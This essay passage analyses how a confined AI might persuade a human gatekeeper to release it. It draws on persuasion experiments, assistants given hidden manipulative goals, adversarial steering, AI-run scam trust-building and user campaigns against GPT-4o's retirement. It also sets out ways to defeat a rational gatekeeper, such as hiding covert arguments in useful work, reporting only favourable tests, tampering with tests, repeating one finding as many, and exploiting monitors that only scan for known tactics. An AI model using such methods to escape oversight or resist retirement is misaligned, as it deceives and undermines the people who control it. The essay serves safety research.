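
Other experiments suggest that changing someone's mind and getting them to act may take different methods. In *Artificial intelligence can persuade people to take political actions* (Hackenburg, Hewitt and colleagues, 2026), AI models asked people to sign real petitions, which required going to a separate website and entering a name and email address. In the larger of two experiments, a conversation with a model raised the share who signed by 19.7 percentage points.

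Telling the model to give information about the issue was among the best of eight strategies for changing opinions but the worst for getting signatures, though it still raised signing by 16.2 percentage points. Letting the model combine all the strategies raised signing the most, by 23.7 percentage points.

Hackenburg and colleagues also found no correlation between how much a version of the AI changed opinions and how many signatures it won. However, the first experiment compared only 15 combinations of model and instructions, and the second only eight. With 15 points, a measured correlation of 0.05 is compatible with a true value anywhere from about −0.5 to 0.5. The result doesn't show that opinions and actions are unrelated, but experiments that measure only opinions are clearly a poor guide to action.

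In the petition data, the AI changed opinions mainly among people who did not yet support the cause, but won signatures mainly among people who already did. A gatekeeper who half believes the AI is safe, or feels uneasy about confining it, may therefore be at greater risk of giving in than their refusals so far suggest, since the AI would only have to get them to act on what they already think.

### Covert and open persuasion

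A boxed AI might hide its arguments for release in months of useful work instead of making them openly. Velez, Nikolovski and Kalla (2026), in *Eight weeks of stealth AI persuasion has little effect on political views*, tested something similar by building a chatbot for everyday use and recruiting 3,160 American voters to use it. For eight weeks, one group's chatbot argued against the user's view of universal basic income, a regular government payment to everyone, whenever the subject came up naturally. The others used an ordinary version, and at the end some of them had one conversation with a chatbot that openly argued against their view.

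Eight weeks of covert argument changed support for a payment of $1,500 a month by 1 percentage point, which could be due to chance. The single open conversation changed it by 21 points. On a finer scale that combined three questions, the covert effect was just large enough to detect and about a tenth the size of the open conversation's effect.

The covert version had few opportunities to bring up basic income. Four in ten users never saw it mention the subject, even though the researchers had added prompts to steer conversations towards the economy. When it did, it typically used about 54 words, compared with 212 in the open conversation. But the lack of opportunities can't fully explain the result, because users whose conversations offered more openings received more than twice as many arguments and their views shifted no further. Users in the covert group were also slightly more likely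 to feel that the chatbot was trying to persuade them, and less willing to keep using it.

*A Framework to Assess the Persuasion Risks Large Language Model Chatbots Pose* (Chen, Kalla and colleagues, 2025) divides persuasion into receiving a message and accepting it. Experiments that pay people to have a conversation guarantee that they receive the message, but people in ordinary life may not receive it. This may be why *Where is all the AI persuasion?* (Tadepalli, 2026) finds no evidence of large effects outside experiments. *AI is a worryingly-good persuader. But don't panic, yet* (Simon, 2026) argues that an ability to persuade may not turn into real influence.

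That reassurance applies much more to voters, who can ignore a chatbot, than to gatekeepers, whose job is to read what the AI writes. The covert experiment is closer to the situation of someone who uses an AI assistant all day and approves its requests. It suggests that brief asides during other work do little to shift opinions, at least with the models and cautious instructions that Velez and colleagues used.

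Knowing that an AI is trying to change one's mind is evidently not enough to stop it from succeeding. Participants in the open conversation could also easily tell what the chatbot was doing, and rated it as far more intent on persuading them than the control group rated theirs, but it still shifted their views.

### What carries over to a gatekeeper

The people in these experiments had little reason to resist persuasion. Most had no strong view on the proposal, had never met the persuader, and lost nothing by changing their answer on a slider. Velez and colleagues chose basic income because they expected opinions about it to be easy to change.

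Effects seem to shrink when people care more. PsyPost, a psychology news site, reports on experiments in which a six-minute conversation with a chatbot shifted support for US presidential candidates by nearly 4 points out of 100, which is large by the standards of political advertising but well below the typical effect on policy questions. The kind of participant also matters. When Velez and colleagues tested their chatbots on an online panel of paid survey-takers, one conversation had between one and a half and more than two times the effect it had on the voters in the main experiment, although the two set-ups also differed in other ways.

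An average shift in opinion also doesn't show how many people would change their answer to a yes-or-no question. A 13-point average could mean that everybody moved 13 points. A gatekeeper whose support for releasing the AI began at 5 out of 100 would then end at 18 and still refuse. It could also mean that 13 people in 100 went from total opposition to total support while the rest stayed where they were, in which case about one gatekeeper in eight would come to favour release. The real pattern must lie somewhere between these extremes, and the headline figures don't show where.

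An AI may be better at weakening people's confidence in their views than at strengthening it. In the experiments behind *AI Weakens, But Does Not Strengthen, Political Attitudes*, conversations with an AI reduced people's confidence in their views for up to 21 days, but did not increase it when the AI tried to. If this holds for gatekeepers, the rule they follow matters a great deal. A gatekeeper who will release the AI unless convinced it is dangerous only needs to lose confidence that it is dangerous, while one who will refuse unless convinced it is safe has to gain confidence that it is safe, which seems harder for an AI to bring about.

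In some ways, a gatekeeper would be in a worse position than the participants in these experiments. Most of the experiments allowed a single conversation of a few minutes, about a subject the participant could have looked up afterwards. A boxed AI might talk to its gatekeeper for months, mainly about its own design and intentions, and it would probably know more about these than anyone who could check its claims. In the contest with experts, the AI's lead over humans was larger among people who knew less about the issue.

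On balance, the experiments are good evidence that an AI can change a gatekeeper's opinion by argument alone. They are weak evidence about whether the gatekeeper would release it, because no participant had to weigh the AI's arguments against a serious loss.

### How far AI is from superpersuasion

By a loose definition, AI is already superpersuasive. It was more persuasive than every kind of human expert in the contest, and its effect was about one and a half times that of the elite debaters. But it lost that advantage when it had to write at human length and speed. The models won by supplying more material, and there was no sign that they understood people more deeply than the best humans do.

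OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework (Beta)* (2023), which set out the risks the company would track in its models, contains a stricter test. It reserved the highest level of persuasion risk, "critical", for a model that could get almost anyone to act on a belief against their own natural interest. In 2025 OpenAI removed persuasion from the risks the framework covers, which Fortune (2025) reports drew criticism. Google DeepMind (2026) has added an exploratory threshold for harmful manipulation to its own safety framework. The threshold covers models that people could misuse to change beliefs and behaviour on a scale that causes severe harm. A gatekeeper would also need to worry about an AI pursuing its own aims.

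An experiment demonstrating superpersuasion of the kind that matters for confinement would need participants who began opposed, knew what the AI was trying to get them to do, and would lose something substantial by giving in. The AI would have to persuade most of them, and the best human persuaders would have to fail with nearly all of them. One win would not be enough, since people playing the AI in the AI-box game already win occasionally.

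Current systems are far from this on every available measure. The strongest combination in the 2025 experiments moved opponents by about a quarter of the scale, on a question they could answer without giving anything up. The best petition result was about 24 extra signatures per 100 people, and signing required only an email address. The best donation result was 21 pence out of a pound that participants had just received. The contest with experts ended in May 2026, and developers have released stronger models since, so these figures are somewhat out of date.

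Nobody knows how quickly the AI's effect shrinks as people have more to lose by giving in. Researchers could find out by repeating the donation experiment with £10, £100 and £1,000 at stake, and rerunning it with each new generation of models. If the effect nearly disappeared at £100, a gatekeeper who believed that release would be catastrophic could be somewhat reassured. If it barely fell, high stakes would protect against persuasion much less than most people assume.

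## Influence that does not work by argument, and how search can find it

The models in the attitude experiments mostly gave people facts and reasons, which a gatekeeper can read, check and reject. A superintelligence might also influence people in ways that nobody, including its designers, has ever described. This is a real concern only if some process could discover those ways. Trial and error is one such process, and ordinary software already uses it on people.

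### Finding what works without knowing why

A news site can show two headlines for the same story to different visitors, count the clicks and keep the more popular one. If it repeats this all day, its headlines get better at attracting clicks, even if nobody there can explain why one wording beats another. Software that works this way is an optimiser. It tries messages, observes or predicts how people respond, keeps what works and tries variations on it.

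In the persuasion experiments of 2025, a second model performed one step of this loop by picking the most promising of at least 12 draft replies. That model only had to predict how much a reply would change the person's mind, so nobody had to know why the reply worked. An optimiser may therefore find a tactic that people have never named.

To run the loop, an AI needs a model of the person, feedback, and room for failed attempts. With a good model, it needs fewer failed attempts with the person, because it can test its approaches on the model first. Every reply provides feedback, since even a gatekeeper who never comes close to releasing the AI reveals what interests them and what they would rather avoid. The AI may also have done most of its searching before it meets the gatekeeper, if its training involved conversations with millions of other people.

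To estimate roughly how much search could add, suppose that the effects of all the messages an AI might write follow a bell curve. On average, the best of 12 messages will be 1.6 standard deviations (the usual measure of spread) above the mean, the best of 1,000 will be 3.2 above, and the best of a million 4.9. Going from a dozen candidates to a million only triples the gain. Errors in the AI's predictions reduce it. If predicted and real effects have a correlation of 0.5, for example, the gain is halved. Under these assumptions, search makes a persuader much better but not irresistible. But if a few rare messages have effects far larger than a bell curve allows, longer searches will continue to produce large gains. Much of the dispute about superhuman persuasion is over whether such messages exist.

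### Steering choices in simple games

Dezfouli, Nock and Dayan (2020), in *Adversarial vulnerabilities of human decision-making*, trained an AI, the adversary, to steer people's choices in a simple game. Training it directly on human players would have taken far too many games, so they first recorded people playing normally and trained a neural network to predict each player's next move. They then trained the adversary to steer this simulated player, and finally tested it on new human players.

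In one game, players repeatedly chose between two squares, and each choice earned a cent or nothing. Before each choice, the adversary decided which squares would pay. Its goal was to make people prefer one target square, but it had to place exactly 25 rewards on each, so it couldn't make the target pay more often. The 157 players still chose the target 70% of the time. In simulations, the adversary placed rewards on the target when the player was likely to choose it, and on the other square when the player would miss them. One simulated player tended to return to the target after an unrewarded choice of the other square, so the adversary learned to place the other square's reward on that next turn.

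Another game tested self-control. Players had to press a key for common symbols and hold back for rare ones. The adversary could change only the order of the symbols and had no information about how each player was doing, yet players made 11.7 errors on average instead of 9.5.

The game closest to persuasion was a test of trust. In each of ten rounds, a human investor could give a trustee any part of 20 units of money. The experimenters tripled the amount, and the trustee chose how much to give back. An adversary playing the trustee to earn as much as possible began with generous repayments, then cut them sharply, and returned nothing in the last round. It earned significantly more than a trustee that repaid at random. When the researchers changed the goal to equal earnings, the same method produced a trustee that narrowed the gap between the two players' earnings.

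The researchers gave the adversary only a goal, and it learned to win people's confidence and then exploit it, a trick swindlers have long used. The way it hid rewards in the two-square game is less familiar, and a player who knew every classic swindle would probably not have noticed it.

The adversary's success also depends on its model of the player. It steered the simulated player to the target 76% of the time and real people 70% of the time. An adversary trained on a standard learning algorithm instead of human data steered the simulated player there only 58% of the time. Dezfouli and colleagues warn that an adversary can push a player into situations missing from the original recordings, where the model predicts poorly. The players had only cents at stake and no reason to suspect that anyone was steering them.

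Some people are much easier to steer than others. *Attractor Inversion*, by George, Iyer and colleagues, fitted small, interpretable models to people playing the two-square and key-pressing games. A player's habits before the adversary intervened predicted how far it would move them, with a correlation of 0.6 in absolute value. The 36% who resisted had started with almost no leaning either way. An adversary could measure these habits to pick the easiest targets. An institution could use the same measurements to choose a gatekeeper, though resistance in a button-pressing game may not carry over to a conversation.

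### Assistants with a hidden goal

In *Human Decision-making is Susceptible to AI-driven Manipulation* (2025), Sabour, Liu and colleagues studied advice rather than games. They asked 233 people to imagine needing help with a purchase, such as a fitness tracker, or with an emotional problem, such as a quarrel with a close friend. Each problem came with four options, one good and three harmful in different ways. Participants rated the options, talked to an assistant for at least ten turns, and rated them again.

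Every participant used the same model, GPT-4o, with one of three sets of instructions. The neutral assistant tried to help. The manipulative assistant had the hidden goal of steering the participant to a particular harmful option. The third assistant had the same goal plus a list of manipulation tactics from psychological research. All three received the participant's personality scores.

About 61% of purchase decisions shifted to a harmful option with the manipulative assistant, and 60% with the one that also had the list. With the neutral assistant, the figure was 28% in the paper's results and 36% in its abstract. For the emotional problems, 42% of decisions shifted with each manipulative assistant and 13% with the neutral one.

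The list of tactics added almost nothing to these rates. This fits the idea that an AI given only a goal can find its own means, but the model had probably already learned the tactics from the vast amount of human writing it was trained on. The list may also have made people more suspicious. In the purchases, 29% of people who used the assistant with the list commented unprompted on signs of an ulterior motive, compared with 13% of those who used the assistant without it. With about 40 people in each group, that difference could be due to chance.

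Most participants rated the manipulative assistants as helpful. But the products were imaginary, and nobody lost anything by choosing badly. Participants were also playing someone else, and may have cared less about that person than about themselves.

Akbulut and colleagues tested the role of manipulative tactics more directly. They gave Google's Gemini 3 Pro a covert goal, such as winning support for a policy. They told one version to use specific manipulative tactics and the other only to pursue the goal without deceiving anyone. A control group read cards slanted towards the same conclusion. In the policy conversations, 30% of replies from the version told to manipulate contained at least one of eight tactics, such as appeals to fear or guilt, compared with 9% from the other version. Both versions changed more minds and won more promises to sign a petition than the cards did, but the two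 versions did not differ significantly from each other.

The other subjects gave mixed results. On health supplements, the version told to manipulate reversed more people's preferences than either the other version or the cards. The version not told to manipulate was worse than the cards at strengthening existing preferences. The frequency of manipulative tactics didn't consistently predict success. A monitor that scans an AI's messages for such tactics would measure how often the AI tries familiar methods, which is a poor guide to how much influence it has.

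Both experiments show what a trained model can do when someone gives it a goal, but neither let the model use its participants' responses to search for what influences them.

### A week of friendly messages

Influence can also come from a relationship, with very little argument. Romance-baiting scams depend on this. The scammer befriends someone by text over weeks or months, then steers them into a fake investment. Gressel, Pankajakshan and colleagues (2025), in *Love, Lies, and Language Models*, interviewed 145 people who had worked inside such operations, many of whom had been trafficked and forced to work there. In one operation of about 300 people that the researchers mapped in detail, 87% of the staff did nothing but find targets and build trust. All 34 insiders interviewed from late 2024 onwards said they used ChatGPT or similar tools every day.

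The researchers then tested whether a language model could build trust on its own. For seven days, 22 volunteers texted two partners, spending at least 15 minutes a day with each. The volunteers believed that both partners were human, but one was an AI with a persona, a memory of earlier chats, delayed replies and occasional typos. The human partners were university staff with six hours of training in the scammers' methods. All conversations stayed platonic.

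On the last day, each partner asked the volunteer to install a harmless app. The AI persuaded 46% of volunteers and the humans 18%, or about ten people and four respectively. The volunteers also trusted the AI more, and typically sent it 70% to 80% of all their messages. One described the AI's company as "almost addictive". Another found the answers so caring that they suspected an AI, but believed the denial when they asked. When the AI forgot a name or introduced itself twice, it apologized for being forgetful, and the volunteers accepted that.

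With so few volunteers, the true difference could be much smaller or larger. Ten of the original 32 had also dropped out. The two partners recommended different apps, and the human partners lacked the experience and desperation of real scammers. Installing an app is a small favour, and it cost the volunteers nothing.

A gatekeeper would know that they were talking to an AI, so it couldn't influence them by passing as human, but its attentiveness might still work. The AI in the study was always available and interested in everything, which a busy human could hardly match. Such messages are also hard to police. When the researchers ran 250 simulated scam conversations through three commercial safety filters, none correctly identified a scam, because each friendly message was innocent on its own.

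### Attachment that nobody planned

The case of GPT-4o suggests that people can become attached to an AI they know is an AI, even if nobody asked it to win them over. Developers commonly train chatbots with a reward that predicts how a person would rate each reply, so training is a search for whatever people approve of. People approve of accurate answers, but they also approve of warmth and flattery, and training rewards all three without distinguishing between them.

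OpenAI launched GPT-4o in May 2024. *The User Side of AI Model Lifecycles* (Wu, 2026) describes what followed. In April 2025 OpenAI withdrew an update that had made the model too flattering and agreeable. On 7 August 2025 it replaced GPT-4o with GPT-5 and removed the older model from ChatGPT. Users protested, many under the slogan "Keep4o", and OpenAI restored GPT-4o. In September the company confirmed that ChatGPT might switch to another model in the middle of a sensitive or emotional conversation, whichever model the user had chosen. OpenAI retired GPT-4o from ChatGPT on 13 February 2026, after about two weeks' notice.

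Wu collected 61,846 public posts from the campaign, covering the eight months to March 2026. Some reactions to the first removal read like grief. A Japanese user in *The GPT-4o Shock* (2025) called the model "a friend of my heart" and had cried all morning. *Please, don't kill the only model that still feels human* (Lai, 2026) found signs of such attachment in 402 of 1,482 sampled posts, or 27%. Other users had the practical complaint that they had spent months building their work around the model's behavior, and the company had taken the model away without warning.

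*Empathy Is Not What Changed* (2026) reports one researcher's view that this is a safety problem, because a model tuned to people's emotions can lead them to oppose its retirement. This is a mild form of the gatekeeper problem, since people defended an AI's continued operation partly out of affection for it. None of these studies reports that GPT-4o sought this outcome. Nor do they prove that training on approval caused the attachment, though the withdrawn update shows that a model can drift towards flattery against its developer's wishes. People can also reasonably prefer a product and object to its removal, so it would be wrong to attribute the whole campaign to manipulation.

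The campaign kept GPT-4o in service for about six more months. OpenAI acknowledged that some users preferred the model's conversational style and needed more time to move their work. But only OpenAI could keep it running, and not everyone there was fond of it. A member of its technical staff who posts as roon called GPT-4o "an insufficiently aligned model" and hoped that it would die soon. If its most devoted users had made the decision, GPT-4o would presumably still be in service.

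### How much stronger could it get?

A superintelligence would presumably search far better than any of these systems. In *Superintelligent Agents Pose Catastrophic Risks*, Bengio, Cohen and colleagues (2025) argue that people have some defences against manipulation by other people, but that a superintelligence might discover very different methods. They compare this to the board game Go, where AI systems found strategies that the best human players had not imagined. They also compare a superintelligence to an adult who can talk a child into something against the child's interest because the adult knows more, reasons better and can foresee the child's reactions.

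A cult leader, a salesman and a gifted politician each strongly influence some people and have no effect on others. An AI that could imitate all of them and pick the right one for each person would influence more people than any single human does, even if it invented no new methods of persuasion.

But Go is unusually well suited to search. Its rules are exact, so a program can simulate the game perfectly, play itself millions of times and determine with certainty who won. An AI has no such simulator for a person. Moods, sleep and events outside the conversation change how the same gatekeeper responds to the same words from one day to the next. This noise makes trial and error slow. Distinguishing a message that works 60% of the time from one that works half the time takes roughly 390 trials of each, by the usual statistical standards. An AI with one gatekeeper can't run that many trials,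 though a company with a million users could run them quickly.

The AI could make up for much of this with what it has learned from other people. The adversary in the two-square game relied on a model built from recordings of people other than the players it steered. It worked because people resemble one another. A superintelligence with a good general model of people might need to learn only which kind of person its gatekeeper is. Such a model helps with regularities that many people share, but the AI would still have to talk to its gatekeeper to find a weakness peculiar to that person.

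Failed attempts also have worse consequences with a person than in a game. A Go program can lose a practice game without harm, but a gatekeeper who notices an attempt at manipulation becomes warier and may tell colleagues or end the conversation. Bengio and colleagues accept that an attempt to persuade the wrong person could expose part of the AI's plan. They suggest the AI could reduce this risk by building trust first, or by nudging someone who is already torn between two choices. Both methods are hard to detect but slow, and a nudge works only on a gatekeeper who is already close to giving in.

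People have been persuading and resisting one another for as long as they have had language, and their success affected how many children they had. Natural selection therefore favored skill in persuasion much more strongly than skill in mathematics, and people may be closer to the best possible performance in persuasion. This is a fair reason to expect AI to surpass people later and by less in persuasion than in mathematics. But that history prepared people for persuaders who get tired, forget what they said and have other friends to see, and the volunteers in the scam experiment faced a persuader without these limits.

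In experiments so far, search has found influence that its designers didn't foresee and that works on strangers. The measured effects are moderate, and they shrink when the optimiser's model of the person is wrong. No experiment came close to finding a message that overrides a determined refusal, but the experiments used far fewer resources than a superintelligence would have.

### Why a slight advantage might be enough

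The argument about ceilings may matter less than it seems. An AI that is only as persuasive as the best humans, or slightly more so, could still get what it wants if it can talk to enough people. It needs only one useful person to agree, and a small chance of persuading each person becomes a large chance of persuading at least one.

Romance-baiting gangs already work this way. They contact people in bulk, drop anyone who is poor, slow to answer or persistently doubtful, and spend their time on the rest. The workers are ordinary people following scripts, yet Gressel and colleagues report that more than $75 billion in stolen cryptocurrency passed through accounts linked to scams in four years. Labour limits the gangs, because every conversation takes a worker's time. An AI would largely remove that limit, although insiders said that trafficked workers were still cheaper than paying for a commercial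 model.

An AI could also make up for weak influence over each person by influencing many people. It could ask each of its mildly attached followers for something small and harmless-looking, then combine the results into something none of them would have agreed to. Bengio and colleagues point out that in a strict hierarchy, where one leader controls many subordinates, influencing the leader is enough.

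The argument depends on three conditions that a confined AI may not meet: the AI can reach many people, a refusal from one doesn't put the others on guard, and at least one of those who give in has the power to help. An AI that approached a thousand employees of the same laboratory would give each of them a chance to report it. The Keep4o campaign had many sympathisers, but none of them could grant what they were asking for. So the argument is much stronger for an AI that the public already uses than for one in a box with a single gatekeeper, whom it can't swap for a more gullible one.

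### A prediction that AI will not do much better than people

In *AI as Normal Technology* (2025), the computer scientists Narayanan and Kapoor predict that AI will not meaningfully outperform trained humans at persuading people to act against their own self-interest. They argue that chance plays a large part in whether such persuasion succeeds, and that skilled people already do about as well as chance allows. They expect the prediction to hold particularly when AI is compared with teams of people using simple automated tools. They acknowledge that it is unclear how much to allow for minor human weaknesses such as limited patience.

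Narayanan and Kapoor attach great importance to self-interest. Many tests of AI persuasion measure only whether people believe a claim, which requires no sacrifice. Others involve a small cost, such as giving a £20 bonus to charity, but Narayanan and Kapoor reply that people often give to charity anyway. A proper test of the prediction would therefore have to compare AI with trained humans at persuading people to do something that really harmed their interests.

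| Evidence | Trained humans as the comparison | An act against the person's interest | Real cost to the person |
|---|---|---|---|
| Opinion contest with debaters and canvassers, 2026 | Yes | No | None |
| Donation experiment, 2026 | Yes | Doubtful, since people give willingly | Up to £1 |
| Gressel and colleagues | Yes, with six hours of training | No, the app was harmless | A little time |
| Sabour and colleagues | No | Yes, but in imaginary situations | None |
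| Akbulut and colleagues | No, slanted cards | Unclear | A bonus of a few dollars at most |
| Dezfouli and colleagues, trust game | No | Yes | Cents |

No experiment in the table meets both conditions, so the prediction is still open. The GPT-4o case doesn't test it either, because there was no human persuader to compare the model with and it is unclear whether the users acted against their own interest.

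The reasoning behind the prediction looks weaker than it did in 2025. A model has raised three times as much money for charity as professional canvassers, which would be impossible if skilled people were close to the limit of what text can achieve. Narayanan and Kapoor could answer that their limit applies only to acts against self-interest, where people resist harder. But they would then need a reason to think that the AI's advantage disappears for those acts.

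They also consider human slowness irrelevant to most tasks. But it mattered in the opinion contest, where the AI lost its whole lead over the debaters when it had to write at human length and speed. This could count for either side. It shows that speed and volume help in persuasion, but it also suggests that people with good writing tools might catch up, and the prediction explicitly allows for such tools.

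A direct test would be hard to run. Akbulut and colleagues consider it indefensible to cause participants real harm, and any experiment that respects this will have lower stakes than real cases. Crime may provide evidence sooner. In the scam operations, the gangs kept the final stage, in which the victim hands over large sums, for their most skilled human staff. The insiders considered this stage too critical to automate. If gangs began giving it to AI because AI brought in more money than their best people, that would be strong evidence against the prediction.

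Even if the prediction is right, it shouldn't reassure a gatekeeper much. Trained humans already persuade some people to hand over their savings to strangers, and amateurs playing the AI-box game have talked gatekeepers into releasing them. An AI no better than these people would still sometimes succeed.

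## How far a rational gatekeeper can be persuaded

The people in these games and experiments could all make reasoning mistakes. Economists have studied a simpler case, in which a biased speaker tries to persuade a listener who draws the right conclusion from everything they hear. In their models, there are limits on how often such a listener gives in, and these limits don't depend on how clever the speaker is.

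Suppose a gatekeeper believes with probability p that releasing the AI is safe, and will release it only if that probability rises to a higher threshold t. The threshold depends on the stakes. If releasing an unsafe AI would be 19 times as bad as releasing a safe one would be good, the gatekeeper should release the AI only when at least 95% sure that it is safe, so t is 0.95. Suppose also that p is 0.05.

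The gatekeeper revises this belief using Bayes' rule, the formula for how evidence should change a belief. The gatekeeper starts with odds of 1 to 19 that release is safe and needs odds of 19 to 1. Each piece of evidence multiplies the odds by how many times more likely a safe AI is to produce it than an unsafe one. The AI therefore has to supply evidence that a safe AI is 19 × 19, or 361, times more likely to produce than an unsafe one.

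### When the AI can choose the test

In *Bayesian Persuasion*, Kamenica and Gentzkow (2011) asked how much a speaker gains by choosing what evidence the listener will see. In their model, the speaker designs a test before knowing the result and can't hide or distort what it shows. The listener knows the design and that it serves the speaker's interests.

Their main example is a prosecutor who wants a conviction whether or not the defendant is guilty. The judge starts out 30% sure of guilt and convicts if at least 50% sure. Out of 100 defendants, a perfectly thorough investigation would lead the judge to convict only the 30 who are guilty. The prosecutor does better with an investigation that incriminates all 30 guilty defendants and 30 of the 70 innocent ones. The judge is then exactly 50% sure of guilt in each of these 60 cases and convicts every time, despite knowing that only half of the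 60 are guilty.

The highest possible chance of release follows from one property of Bayes' rule. Before seeing any evidence, the gatekeeper can't expect it to raise their belief on average, because they would then have reason to raise it already. The beliefs they might end up with, weighted by how likely each one is, must therefore average to p. Let r be the chance of release. When the gatekeeper releases the AI, their belief is at least t, and when they refuse, it is at least zero. So:

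p ≥ r × t + (1 − r) × 0, which gives r ≤ p/t

In the example, p/t is 0.05/0.95, or about 5.3%. To reach this limit, the AI needs a test that every safe AI passes and that one in 361 unsafe AIs passes. Out of 10,000 AIs, all 500 safe ones pass, as do about 26 of the 9,500 unsafe ones. The gatekeeper releases all 526, and about 95% of them are safe.

A perfect test would have released the 500 safe AIs, so control over the design adds only 26 releases. The prosecutor doubled the number of convictions because the judge's threshold was much lower. The gatekeeper's starting belief matters just as much:

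| Starting belief p | Threshold t | Highest chance of release | Chance that an unsafe AI gets out |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.05 | 0.50 | 10% | 5.3% |
| 0.05 | 0.95 | 5.3% | 0.3% |
| 0.50 | 0.95 | 52.6% | 5.3% |
| 0.90 | 0.95 | 94.7% | 47% |

A gatekeeper who is already 90% sure gets little protection from demanding 95%, since nearly half of all unsafe AIs could get past them.

The limit holds however long the conversation lasts. If the AI talked to the gatekeeper every day for a year, and the gatekeeper released it the first time their belief reached t, the chance of release would still be at most p/t. Kamenica and Gentzkow also prove that the speaker gains at least as much in their model as through any other form of communication with the same listener, so the AI can't beat the limit by talking instead of offering a test.

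A boxed AI may not be able to reach the limit either, because the limit assumes that the gatekeeper can trust the result. Kamenica and Gentzkow give registered drug trials as a case where this assumption is reasonable, since researchers must record the design before they collect any data. *Persuasion via Weak Institutions* (Lipnowski, Ravid and Shishkin, 2022) studies a speaker who commissions a study but has some chance of influencing the report. A small increase in this chance can make the speaker's gain drop abruptly. In the gatekeeper example, the drop comes when an unsafe AI has more than a one in 361 chance of faking a pass. A pass can then no longer make the gatekeeper 95% sure that the AI is safe, and the chance of release falls from 5.3% to zero. An unsafe AI therefore benefits from tampering only if the gatekeeper underestimates how easily it can tamper.

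### When the AI can only talk

Economists call a message cheap talk if the sender loses nothing by sending it and the listener can't check it. An AI's claim that its goals are safe is cheap talk. If the AI wants release whether or not it is safe, and the gatekeeper knows this, no such message can get it out.

To see why, suppose that some message led to release. Every AI would send it, because safe and unsafe AIs both want to get out. The gatekeeper would then get the same message from 95 unsafe AIs for every five safe ones, and would still be only 5% sure that release was safe. They would refuse, which contradicts the assumption. A more eloquent message fails for the same reason, as long as an unsafe AI could write it too.

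*Cheap Talk* (Farrell and Rabin, 1996) illustrates the point with a job applicant, Sally, who knows her own ability. The employer wants to give her a demanding job if her ability is high and an easy one if it is low. If Sally wants the demanding job whatever her ability, the employer learns nothing when she claims high ability. But if she would be bored by the easy job when her ability is high and overwhelmed by the demanding one when it is low, she has no reason to lie, so the employer can believe what she says.

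A gatekeeper could likewise learn something from an AI's words if safe and unsafe AIs wanted different things. Suppose the gatekeeper offers a choice between staying in the box with more computing power and being released under inspectors who can read the AI's internal workings. A safe AI might choose release, while an unsafe one that expected the inspectors to expose it might prefer the box. The gatekeeper could then tell them apart by their answers. However, an unsafe superintelligence that expected to fool the inspectors would also ask for release, and the gatekeeper would again learn nothing from its answer.

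Interests can also partly overlap. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) showed that a speaker can then communicate, but only vaguely, and that the listener learns more when their preferences are closer. For example, an AI might want slightly more computing time for a task than the gatekeeper would grant if they knew what the task needed. The gatekeeper can't trust an exact figure, because the AI would inflate it slightly. But they may be able to trust "a little" or "a lot", if claiming a lot when it needs a little would get the AI far more than it wants.

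Talk is also more effective when the gatekeeper has several things to grant. Lipnowski and Ravid (2020), in *Cheap Talk with Transparent Motives*, studied speakers whose wishes don't depend on the truth. Such a speaker does no better than by staying silent when there is only one proposal, but can do better when there are two. In their example, a think tank advises a lawmaker on two reforms, exactly one of which is good. The lawmaker thinks each is equally likely to be the good one and wants to be 75% sure before passing either. The think tank would like either to pass but values the second twice as much as the first.

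If the lawmaker always followed its advice, the think tank would always recommend the second reform. Instead, the lawmaker always follows a recommendation of the first reform but follows a recommendation of the second only half the time. The think tank values a 50% chance of the second reform as much as the certainty of the first, so it gains nothing by lying. It recommends the second reform whenever that reform is good, and also a third of the time when it is bad, which leaves the lawmaker exactly 75% sure that the second reform is good. A recommendation of the first reform is always true.

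Similarly, a gatekeeper who is sure that one of two permissions is harmless, but doesn't know which, could learn something from an AI that wants either. This doesn't hurt the gatekeeper if they are right that one is harmless. But if they believe it only because the AI told them so, the AI can now talk them into granting a request that it couldn't have talked them into before.

Real gatekeepers probably give talk more weight than these models predict. Farrell and Rabin observe that people seem to lie less, and to question each other's statements less, than game theory predicts. Questioning less serves people well when those around them are mostly honest, but an unsafe AI could exploit it.

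### Where the limits fail

Tadepalli (2022), in *Bayesian Persuasion?*, asked LessWrong readers whether Kamenica and Gentzkow's model could help people learn from a persuasive AI. Eric Neyman replied that the model assumes a complete list of possible states of the world and a speaker bound to the truth, and that getting an AI to tell the truth is the much bigger challenge. Charlie Steiner pointed out that an AI might get the judge to depart from Bayes' rule. The p/t limit can fail if the list is incomplete, the speaker lies, or the judge departs from Bayes' rule.

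First, the gatekeeper's starting belief may be wrong. Suppose they think half of all such AIs are safe when only one in 100 is. They will be satisfied with a test that passes every safe AI and 5.3% of unsafe ones, because they calculate that 95% of the AIs that pass are safe. In fact, 84% of the AIs that pass are unsafe. The gatekeeper has updated correctly on the test result, and would go on believing the AI was probably safe until after its release.

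A gatekeeper may also have left the truth off their list of possibilities. Galperti (2015) studied persuaders who understand the world better than their audience and can surprise it with something it had considered impossible. Bayes' rule can't describe how the audience responds, because no evidence can raise a probability of zero. A superintelligence would presumably know of many such surprises, and the p/t limit doesn't restrict what a gatekeeper believes after one.

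Evidence can mislead even if every item is genuine. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* describes a large class of models in which speakers can withhold information but can't lie. A gatekeeper who knows what the AI could have shown them can treat anything missing as bad news. This defence fails if they don't know how much there was to show. Suppose that safe AIs pass every test of a certain kind and unsafe ones pass half the time. A safe AI is then 512 times as likely as an unsafe one to pass nine tests in a row, which is enough to get an AI with nine passes released. But an unsafe AI that took 20 tests and reported only its passes would have at least nine to report about three times in four.

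People also tend to count the same evidence more than once. In *Persuasion with Correlation Neglect*, Levy, Moreno de Barreda and Razin (2022) proved that a speaker who can send unlimited signals can make a listener believe anything if the listener treats related signals as independent.

The limit breaks down quickly if the gatekeeper counts one finding several times. Suppose a weak finding raises the gatekeeper's belief that release is safe from 5% to 10%, and the AI presents it as eight separate findings. The correct belief is still 10%, but Levy and colleagues show that a listener who takes the findings as independent multiplies the odds by the same factor eight times. The odds rise to almost 21 to 1, so the gatekeeper is 95.4% sure and releases the AI. A finding this weak can turn up for as many as 47% of unsafe AIs, whereas at most one in 361 could get past a gatekeeper who counted each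 finding once.

If the AI can send more copies, the finding can be weaker still. Passing a test that all safe AIs and 99% of unsafe ones pass is very weak evidence of safety, but 586 copies of the result would be enough to persuade a gatekeeper who counts each copy as new evidence. Some people in the persuasion experiments may have made this mistake, since the number of factual claims predicted how far they moved, but the experiments didn't test for it.

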